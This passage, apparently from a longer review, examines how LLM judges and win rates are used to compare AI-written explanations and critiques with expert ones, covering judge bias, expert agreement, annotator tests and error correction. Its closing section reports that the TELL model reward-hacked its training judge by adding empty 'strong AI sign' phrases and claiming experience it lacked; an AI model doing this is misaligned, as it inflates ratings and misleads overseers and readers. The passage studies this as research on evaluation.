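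Qwen3-235B was also the worst of the four judges the team tested. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.467, compared with 0.636 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a rank correlation can be high even when the judge misplaces the human drafts, which is the one placing that matters. A judge could reach 0.82 by ranking all nine AI systems in the same order as the experts and putting the human drafts sixth.

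### Experts agree on some questions and not on others

The team also measured how often two experts gave the same answer, and how often Qwen3-235B agreed with a second LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Question | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
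| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

On overall utility, the judges agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other even more often, and Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts much less often. A paper that reported only the agreement between its judges would leave out both of these facts. The figures in the first column are a little hard to interpret because the judge got half credit whenever an expert called a tie or said that both drafts were bad, which pulls the figures towards 50%.

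The experts are a much weaker standard on two questions, support for claims and research suggestions. They agreed with each other on only 55.6% of pairs, and the judge agreed with them slightly more often than that on research suggestions. *LitReview Arena* attributes the judges' high agreement with each other on these two questions to a shared preference for polished machine prose. That may well be right, but the same figures would appear if the judges consistently applied the same rule to questions on which the experts have no common view.

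Giving the judge examples of expert verdicts helped a lot with two of the models. The team's calibrated judge, LitJudge, gets up to nine examples with each new pair: earlier comparisons with a similar structure, others on a similar topic, and research gaps taken from human-written reviews. These raised the rank correlation with experts on overall utility from 0.467 to 0.792 with Qwen3-235B and from 0.809 to 0.976 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 0.636 to 0.673 with Llama. With a correlation of 0.976, Claude can't have ranked the human drafts lower than second.

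Part of the improvement comes from having any examples at all. When the team gave Qwen3-235B the same number of examples chosen at random, its correlation rose to 0.634, about half the full gain. The examples and the test pairs came from the same 500 comparisons, but the team reports that the improvement carried over to areas of AI left out of the examples.

Experts sometimes prefer a model's writing to a human's. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, for example, programmers who compared code critiques blind usually preferred the model's. A judge biased towards machine text would have picked the same overall winner as the experts there, but not here. So checking a judge on one kind of writing doesn't show that it is reliable on another.

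### When a machine wrote both sides

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for LLM judges. Its system looks for promising research ideas that people are unlikely to think of. It breaks 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, then searches for sets of three that fit together but that no existing group of researchers seems likely to combine. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose sets from the same list. Experts and an LLM judge assessed the resulting proposals blind. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between experts.

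It may seem odd that a judge can agree with experts more than they agree among themselves, but it needs no special insight. Suppose the experts share an underlying view, and each one's verdict independently reflects it with probability q. Two experts then agree when both follow the shared view or both depart from it:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58, so q = 0.7

A judge that always gave the shared view would agree with a single expert 70% of the time. On these assumptions, 68% is close to the best possible score, and the judge would have followed the shared view in about 95% of comparisons. Real experts differ in ability and can make the same mistakes, so the calculation is only a guide to interpreting such figures.

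This doesn't contradict the result for literature reviews, because a machine wrote both texts in every pair. Suppose a judge scores each text like this:

score = quality + m, if a machine wrote the text

score = quality, if a person wrote it

When the judge compares two machine texts, m cancels out, but not when it compares a machine text with a human one. A judge with a large enough m could therefore agree with experts about every pair of machine texts and still always prefer the machine text to the human one.

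In the study by Artiles and colleagues, m should cancel almost exactly, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up every method's ideas with the same prompt. That was a sensible way to find out which method has better ideas, but it means we can't infer from the 68% whether the same judge would be fair to a proposal written by a person. A judge's agreement with experts can depend heavily on who wrote the text. In the literature-review ratings, one judge agreed closely with experts on machine-written reviews but not at all on human-written ones.

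### How expert verdicts are made

Experts may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them read carelessly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The test needed human verdicts that other researchers would also reach, so Baig and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement caused by careless reading.

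Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. They first worked alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss disagreements within each pair, and could change their scores afterwards. To test whether discussion had improved the scores, the team compared each pair's scores with the other pair's, because two people who had just talked might agree only because one had persuaded the other.

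The table gives the agreement with the other pair for proposals that answered the same prompt.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| **All verdicts** | **53%** | **49%** |

The starting figure of 53% is barely better than tossing a coin. Discussion alone didn't raise it, but keeping only the confident verdicts raised it to 59%, and doing both raised it to 68%. However, the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 verdicts after discussion, so its margin of error is at least 11 points, and the combined effect could be much smaller than it looks.

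The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and added pairs of proposals written for different prompts. This gave them 92 pairs. The researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion agreed with an estimated 77% of the final verdicts.

Each of these steps discards verdicts that other researchers would likely dispute. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because a question without a dependable answer can't be marked, but it is risky when checking a win rate. The study also includes close comparisons, and a judge will probably agree with experts less often on those than on clear ones. Researchers who use discussion and confidence ratings should also report the judge's agreement with experts on the full sample.

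The recorded discussions also show roughly how much disagreement can be removed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A second look can fix most of these. But in another 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work in practice, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Rereading will not settle that kind of disagreement, such as when two teachers disagree about whether a weak statistic matters more than a missing group of readers.

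Models did poorly on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The rest scored from about 41% upwards, within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. There were also too few pairs to say much about which models are better.

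Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to two biases. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs with different prompts, where this was less of a problem, Fable 5 reached 69%.

Both studies asked judges to choose between machine-written research proposals. Yet one study's judge came close to the best possible agreement with experts, while the models in the other barely beat chance. Differences in the topics, the prompts and how the pairs were chosen could all have contributed. Researchers can't assume that a judge validated on one set of proposals will work on another, let alone on comments about essays.

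### The alternative annotator test

No fixed level of agreement shows that a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking instead whether the judge agrees with a group of people about as well as another member of the group would. The test works like this, taking three teachers as the people:

1. The three teachers and the LLM judge all assess the same 50 to 100 pairs of comments.
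2. Leave out one teacher. For each pair, find the share of the remaining teachers who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the teacher left out.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as that teacher's, and how often the teacher's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly above the teacher's figure minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
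5. Repeat this for each teacher, and correct the results for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the share of teachers that the judge has beaten. If it is at least half, the judge passes.

Calderon and colleagues call this last figure the "winning rate", which is easy to confuse with a win rate. The winning rate is the share of human annotators whom the judge can replace, while the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. The winning rate doesn't depend on which text the judge prefers, so a judge could have a winning rate of 100% in a study where the model's win rate is 20%.

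The allowance matters more than it might seem. The team uses 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, on the grounds that experts cost more. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the judge does at least as well as the first teacher on 80 and the teacher does at least as well as the judge on 84. The teacher is ahead by 0.04. The test statistic is:

t = (average difference − ε) ÷ standard error = (0.04 − 0.20) ÷ 0.060 = −2.7

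This is low enough for the judge to beat the teacher, even though the teacher agreed with the others slightly more often. Without the allowance, t would be +0.7 and the judge would not have beaten anyone. Passing the test with ε = 0.2 therefore shows that the judge is good enough for its price, but does not show that it is as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions. With a basic prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. The two exceptions were a set of summaries and MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two conversations with chatbots. Two models passed on the summaries once their prompts included four examples with human labels. A majority vote among several models did no better than one model given the examples.

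MT-Bench is the dataset most like a comparison of explanations, and no model passed on it with any of the prompts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time, close to the experts' 66% agreement with each other, but its winning rate was zero. The dataset probably contributed to this, because most of its pairs had only two expert verdicts, so leaving out one expert left a single opinion to compare with. The team notes that a judge is unlikely to pass when the people it is compared with disagree a lot, so a failure may be due to the experts' disagreement as much as to the judge.

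*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people assessed different items, as often happens when experts have little time. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the group drops meaningfully. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended most on the task.

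Neither test checks whether a judge's mistakes favour one side. Suppose experts prefer the model's comment on 50 of 100 essays, and a judge disagrees with them on 20. If ten mistakes favour the model and ten favour the teacher, the model's win rate is still 50%. If all 20 favour the model, its win rate rises to 70%. The judge agrees with the experts on 80% of the essays in both cases. A judge can therefore agree with experts often enough to pass and still be unfit for measuring a win rate.

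### Correcting a win rate for the judge's mistakes

To correct for the direction of the mistakes, researchers need two figures from the comparisons that experts have also judged:

- *a* is the chance that the judge picks the model when an expert would.
- *b* is the chance that the judge picks the model when an expert would not.

A perfect judge has a = 1 and b = 0. If *t* is the win rate that experts would give, the judge's win rate, *w*, is made up of two parts:

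w = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives the corrected win rate:

t = (w − b) ÷ (a − b)

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Nobody knows *a* and *b* for TELL's judges, so the table applies some invented values to TELL's win rate of 72.3%.

| *a* | *b* | Calculation | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
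| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.523 ÷ 0.60 | 87% |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.273 ÷ 0.40 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.123 ÷ 0.30 | 41% |

The judges' win rate for the model would be 72.3% in all three rows. In the first, the judges err equally often in both directions, which pulls the win rate towards 50%, so the correction raises it. In the second, the judges' errors favour the model, but experts would still prefer TELL's explanations in most comparisons. In the third, the errors favour the model more strongly, and experts would prefer the human comments.

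The corrected rate is above 50% whenever *w* is greater than the average of *a* and *b*. For TELL, the corrected rate would favor the experts' comments if *a* and *b* added up to more than about 1.45. Judges would be at that threshold if they picked the model in 90% of the comparisons where an expert would and in 55% of those where an expert wouldn't.

The formula fails when *a* and *b* are nearly equal, because the judge's choice then carries almost no information about the expert's. Qwen3-235B may have been such a judge for literature reviews by GPT-5.2. If it picked GPT-5.2's draft nearly every time, *a* and *b* were both close to 1, and no correction could recover what the experts preferred.

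The comparisons used to estimate *a* and *b* also have to resemble the ones being corrected. Pairs of machine texts are unsuitable because neither candidate is human. Sets without difficult cases are also unsuitable, such as the benchmark from which Baig and colleagues removed them.

Even with a suitable sample, the correction is imprecise. Suppose experts judge 200 randomly chosen TELL comparisons, each about a different article, and the results give the values in the second row. The corrected win rate is 68%, but its margin of error is about 17 points (51% to 85%) because dividing by 0.40 magnifies every error in the three estimates.

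The experts' own verdicts on those 200 comparisons would give a margin of only about 6.5 points. A researcher who has those verdicts should report their result directly and use the formula only when *a* and *b* come from an earlier, similar study.

The LLM verdicts can still make the estimate more precise. Researchers can calculate how often experts prefer the model when the judges chose the model, and how often they prefer it when the judges chose the human. They then average the two rates, weighting each by how often the judges chose that side in the full study. With judges like those in the second row, the thousands of extra verdicts would narrow the margin from about 6.5 points to 6.1.

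## What a win rate does not show

TELL's win rate of 72.3% against the five experts' comments doesn't show whether its explanations were true, or whether a professor who read them would make fairer decisions. The same would be true if human experts had done the ranking and produced the same win rate, although the figure would then not need correcting for the biases of language models.

### The average expert and the best one

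TELL's average rank is about 2.4 out of six. Very different models could have that average.

| Hypothetical model | First places | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks second on 61.5% of articles and third on the rest | 0% | 72.3% |
| Beats four experts 90.4% of the time each and always loses to the fifth | 0% | 72.3% |
| Ranks first on 72.3% of articles and last on the rest | 72.3% | 72.3% |

The model in the top row never writes the best explanation of an article, but it never writes a bad one either. Hiring the fifth expert would be better than using the model in the middle row. The model in the bottom row usually beats all five experts, but on more than a quarter of articles its explanation is worse than any of their comments, which would matter a lot if those explanations accompanied false accusations.

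Creo and Ranganath could tell these cases apart using the rankings they already have. The simplest addition would be the share of rankings that put TELL first, which would be about 17% if the rankings were random. They could also report each expert's win rate against the other five candidates. The win rates in a ranking of six average 50%, so if TELL's is 72.3%, the experts' must average 45.5%. One expert could still have a higher win rate than TELL, such as 85%.

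One of the five experts in the study by Russell and colleagues made nearly half of the group's wrong verdicts, so the experts differ in skill as detectors. Good detectors don't necessarily write good explanations, but we can't learn much about any one expert from an average over five such different people.

The judges' quality scores could show how much TELL wins or loses by, which ranks do not. In the published example, TELL's score is 0.53 above the average of the five experts' scores but only 0.12 above the best. Reporting both gaps for every article would show whether TELL usually wins narrowly and whether it sometimes loses badly. But judges may use the scoring scale differently, which is a good reason to keep the win rate as the main figure.

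### What the experts were asked to write

The five experts didn't know that a judge would later compare their comments with a model's explanations and look for concreteness and falsifiability. They also knew more than they wrote in their comments. For a guide to the signs of AI writing, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues, more than 20 times the fee for commenting on an article.

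The photo critiques have a similar problem. Ghiasvand and colleagues took the three highest-voted comments on each post, and a comment needed only five words to qualify. The commenters were helping strangers online and probably didn't think much about being complete.

Researchers could test how much the assignment matters by showing the experts the judges' criteria and having them comment on a few dozen new articles, with more time and better pay. If the model's win rate then fell from 72% to 55%, most of its lead would have come from the assignment rather than a difference in skill.

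The choice of expert can matter as much as the assignment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the original peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models. Scientists from the relevant subfields named the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper, and said which AI reviews were at least as good.

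| AI reviewer | At least as good as the best human | At least as good as the worst human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 30.3% | 59.6% |

These figures aren't quite win rates, because they count a tie as a win for the AI. However, the scientists chose the best human only after reading the reviews, which lowers the AI's figures because that opponent is tougher than a good reviewer picked in advance. Still, GPT-5.2's figure varies by 25 points depending on the opponent, more than the 22 points by which TELL's win rate exceeds 50%.

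An average or even mediocre opponent can be the right one, because a company that would otherwise send code to its usual contractors needs to know whether the model beats them. McAleese and colleagues compared their model with the kind of people who checked code for ChatGPT. They blamed the contractors' weaker results mainly on shorter reviews, then on gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library, and then on the difficulty of the bugs. The result is useful for deciding whether to replace or assist those contractors, but it doesn't show that the model beats the best programmers.

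### Convincing, correct and faithful

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, correct if its claims are true, and faithful if it reports what led the model to its verdict. A win rate for being convincing measures plausibility, but it measures correctness and faithfulness only as far as the judge can detect them.

In explaining its verdict on a paragraph about France that names Berlin as the capital, TELL treated the claim that Aldi is French as strong evidence of AI, since models get facts wrong. But Creo and Ranganath write that they had thought of the Aldi joke themselves. TELL's verdict was correct, and Aldi is not French, but the reasoning that connected the two was wrong. A fact-checker would have passed this explanation, because only someone who knew how the paragraph was written could spot the problem.

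Faithfulness is even harder to judge from outside. Creo and Ranganath criticise detectors that produce a score first and explain it afterwards, and they describe explanation as inherent to TELL. TELL writes its notes on individual passages before its overall verdict, but it gives the label before the reason in each note and in the verdict itself.

TELL's training also included justifying answers it had already been given. During reinforcement learning, Creo and Ranganath inserted the correct label into some of the model's attempts. GPT-5.5 had written most of the earlier training examples in a similar way. Its prompt included the label and both a human and an AI version of each text, with instructions to annotate one version without mentioning the other.

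None of this proves that TELL's reasons are unfaithful. Researchers could test whether they are faithful by editing the article. If TELL cites an idiom as a sign of a human author, they could replace the idiom with plain words and run TELL again. If the idiom influenced the verdict, replacing it should lower the "human" score more than a similar edit to a passage that TELL didn't mention.

### Good critiques with invented faults

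OpenAI's 2024 study of code critiques is an early example of people preferring critiques that contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of critiques. Programmers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors, and more than 80% of the time on bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did. But its critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones, though fewer than ChatGPT's.

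The 63% win rate doesn't show how many imaginary bugs came with the real ones. The programmers' preference was reasonable, since finding a real bug may be worth the effort of dismissing two imaginary ones, but someone with less experience might change code that was already correct. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

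McAleese and colleagues warned that preferences may overestimate a model's performance because style affects them. They also expected people to struggle to check obscure claims and to notice what a critique had missed. They therefore planted bugs, since someone who already knows about a bug can easily check whether a critique mentions it.

CriticGPT is now an old model, and Kim and colleagues' study is a better guide to recent ones. The team split the human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing them. The table gives averages across papers, and its last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

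| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made incorrect or unclear criticisms about twice as often as the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. The limit of five criticisms per paper probably helped the AI reviewers, because they could keep to their strongest points while the human reviewers also listed minor ones.

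The study also gives a good reason to use overall comparisons. The scientists' overall verdicts ranked the three AI reviewers in the same order as the last column, so a quick comparison can rank models about as well as hundreds of hours of checking. The overall verdicts did less well at comparing models with people. In the last column, Claude and Gemini were roughly level with the best human, but the scientists considered the two models' reviews at least as good in less than a third of cases.

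One likely reason is the number of good criticisms. Across all the papers, the scientists rated 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers as meeting all three standards, compared with 259 by GPT-5.2. (Either total can count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it.) Average quality doesn't reflect the number of criticisms, and a win rate doesn't show whether the judge gave more weight to quality or quantity.

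*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received an AI review. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also considered the AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points, and to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38. The reviews were labeled "AI" and people chose whether to respond, so the survey is a poor substitute for a blind test. It does show that people can prefer a review on some criteria while trusting it less on others.

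Judges can't be relied on to notice false claims. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. Some of the prompts used to write these explanations left out the viewer's history and how the system chose the film. Neither the people nor the models reliably detected content that wasn't factual, and the researchers recommend checking facts separately.

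For comments on an article or essay, researchers could check each statement, as Sun and colleagues did, and publish the result next to the win rate. For example, a study could report that the model won 72% of comparisons and that 9% of its statements were false, compared with 4% of the experts' statements.

### Good comments that all make the same point

A win rate is calculated from judgments of individual comments, so it doesn't show which points would be lost if models wrote all the comments. Suppose three models each tell the student with the library essay that the statistic has no source, and each comment beats both teachers' comments. All three models have a win rate of 100%, but with only their comments, the student would read about the statistic three times and never about the people who go to the library to keep warm.

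Kim and colleagues found that AI peer reviewers repeated one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers did. They compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs written by two AI models made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs written by two people. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. Ghiasvand and colleagues also found that models repeated themselves across several critiques of one photograph, while people's critiques varied.

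Replacing only one of several human reviewers with an AI seems to lose much less. An AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, about the same as the 25.8% that a second human made. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer made, and the scientists considered 82% of those correct.

Researchers can measure coverage by using faults they already know about. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and tested whether their system found them. For essays, a few teachers could agree on a list of faults before seeing any comments. Researchers could then count how many of those faults each comment mentions, and how many a set of three comments mentions between them. An expert would also have to check any points that aren't on the list.

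### Whether readers decide better

Nobody has tested whether TELL's explanations help readers make better decisions, but *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested other explanations on nearly the same task. Volunteers saw short texts, half of them Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and half rewritten by GPT-5.4. With each text, they saw a list of features to look for, written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. The lists didn't give a verdict.

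The volunteers made 21,263 decisions and got 51.3% right, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI ones. The models were good at detecting AI text themselves, but their lists tended to include signs of a human author even when the text was AI-generated.

Shu and colleagues then used these decisions to train a small program that predicts what a reader will decide after seeing a text and list. They retrained a Qwen model to write lists that the program predicted would lead readers to the right answer. In a new randomised experiment, people who saw these lists were right 63.8% of the time. That was more than eight percentage points above every alternative, including a model trained on human preferences and one trained on a language model's guesses about what readers would decide.

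This is fairly direct evidence that people don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. It also suggests that a language model can't simply replace the reader. But the texts were short, the readers were unpaid volunteers, and a 63.8% success rate is far too low to justify accusing a student of cheating.

TELL also gives readers a verdict, so a good explanation might persuade them to accept a wrong verdict. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged whether a model's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Four of the answers were wrong. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and the acceptance rate for right answers.

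| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full record of the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

An argument for the answer made people accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results don't fully support this, because people were just as accurate overall when they saw the full record of the model's reasoning. With about 200 judgments in each row, a six-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

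The table is still a good reason to report the two kinds of mistake separately. If a professor wrongly accepts a verdict of "AI", an innocent student may be punished, so an explanation that raises overall accuracy could still do harm. In the 2026 study *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations also made people rely more on a model's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy didn't improve.

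The best evidence that people do prefer the more useful explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants rated a language model's explanations more favourably than the other kinds of support, and also did best with them. They answered 72.5% of questions correctly with these explanations, compared with 55.5% with expert explanations and 48.5% with only the AI's predictions. The AI alone got 60%. A judge who shared the participants' preferences would have chosen the more useful explanations in this study.

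Even so, the participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Preference may also be a better guide on the LSAT because a careful reader can check each step of the argument. It's much harder to check a claim that a certain phrase is typical of AI.

Language models may be able to predict whether an explanation is useful if researchers ask about it directly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a 2026 study, examined explanations of why a system had denied a request. The researchers counted an explanation as useful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, which they could check. GPT-6 Luna distinguished useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of 0.97 when asked whether the advice would work, and 0.89 when asked separately about overall quality. But Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 on the direct question, so researchers would have to test a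 judge on known outcomes before relying on it.

A proper test of TELL would give some professors only the article, others the article with TELL's explanation, and others the article with an expert's comment. It would have to include articles that TELL gets wrong, and count false accusations separately from missed AI texts. Each group would need to make about 350 independent decisions for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct. Decisions by the same professor aren't fully independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher.

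### Training against a judge

TELL's win rate is also weaker evidence because its training rewarded explanations that another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rated as credible. Grok scored each reason from 0 to 1 on how well it identified a specific cause that would lead an AI or a person to produce the text.

TELL learned to raise its ratings without giving better reasons, a problem known as reward hacking. It began adding "this is a very common strong AI sign" to every note on an AI passage, and its ratings went up even though the phrase contains almost no information. It also claimed experience it didn't have, such as having seen the author's punctuation in other texts. In response, Creo and Ranganath changed the judge's prompt so that the judge considered only the quality of the explanation and ignored anything it couldn't verify.

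That removed the tricks they had noticed, but there may have been others harder to see. Some of TELL's published notes still describe a clue as "a strong AI tell" or "a very strong sign", though usually with a reason attached. The published training prompt also tells the judge to reward explanations that sound like a human reviewer over polished ones, and one of its worked examples gives a higher rating partly because the language is "a bit chatty". So the training may have rewarded tone as well as good evidence.

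The five judges that compared TELL with the experts applied criteria similar to those used to train TELL, including giving specific details and a checkable reason why they matter. TELL had in effect been trained for this comparison, unlike the experts.

A new judge that shares some of the training judge's errors can overstate how much training improved the explanations. Suppose the training judge's score is the sum of an explanation's real quality and the judge's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If training selects the explanations with the highest scores, on average half of their advantage is real quality and half is error in their favour. A new judge with unrelated errors would measure only the real half. If the new judge's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the training judge's, about what Kohli found between judges on a different task,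 it would also count 40% of the other half as quality, and the improvement would look 40% larger than it is.

It counts in TELL's favour that Grok wasn't one of the five judges and that their prompt told them to ignore writing style. Practising for a test can also teach real skills, and a model that learns to give specific reasons may explain better. TELL certainly learned more than tricks, because its AUROC, which measures whether its verdicts are right, rose from 0.638 before reinforcement learning to 0.927 afterwards. But that rise doesn't show whether its reasons are right.

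A model trained on ratings should also be tested on something its training didn't reward. CriticGPT, for example, learned from ratings but also caught more planted bugs, which a pleasing tone can't explain. Shu and colleagues trained their model with a program that predicts readers' decisions, then tested the model on real readers. Researchers could compare TELL's explanations from before and after reinforcement learning. If the win rate rose but the share of true statements and the accuracy of readers' decisions stayed the same, the training would mostly have taught TELL to please judges.
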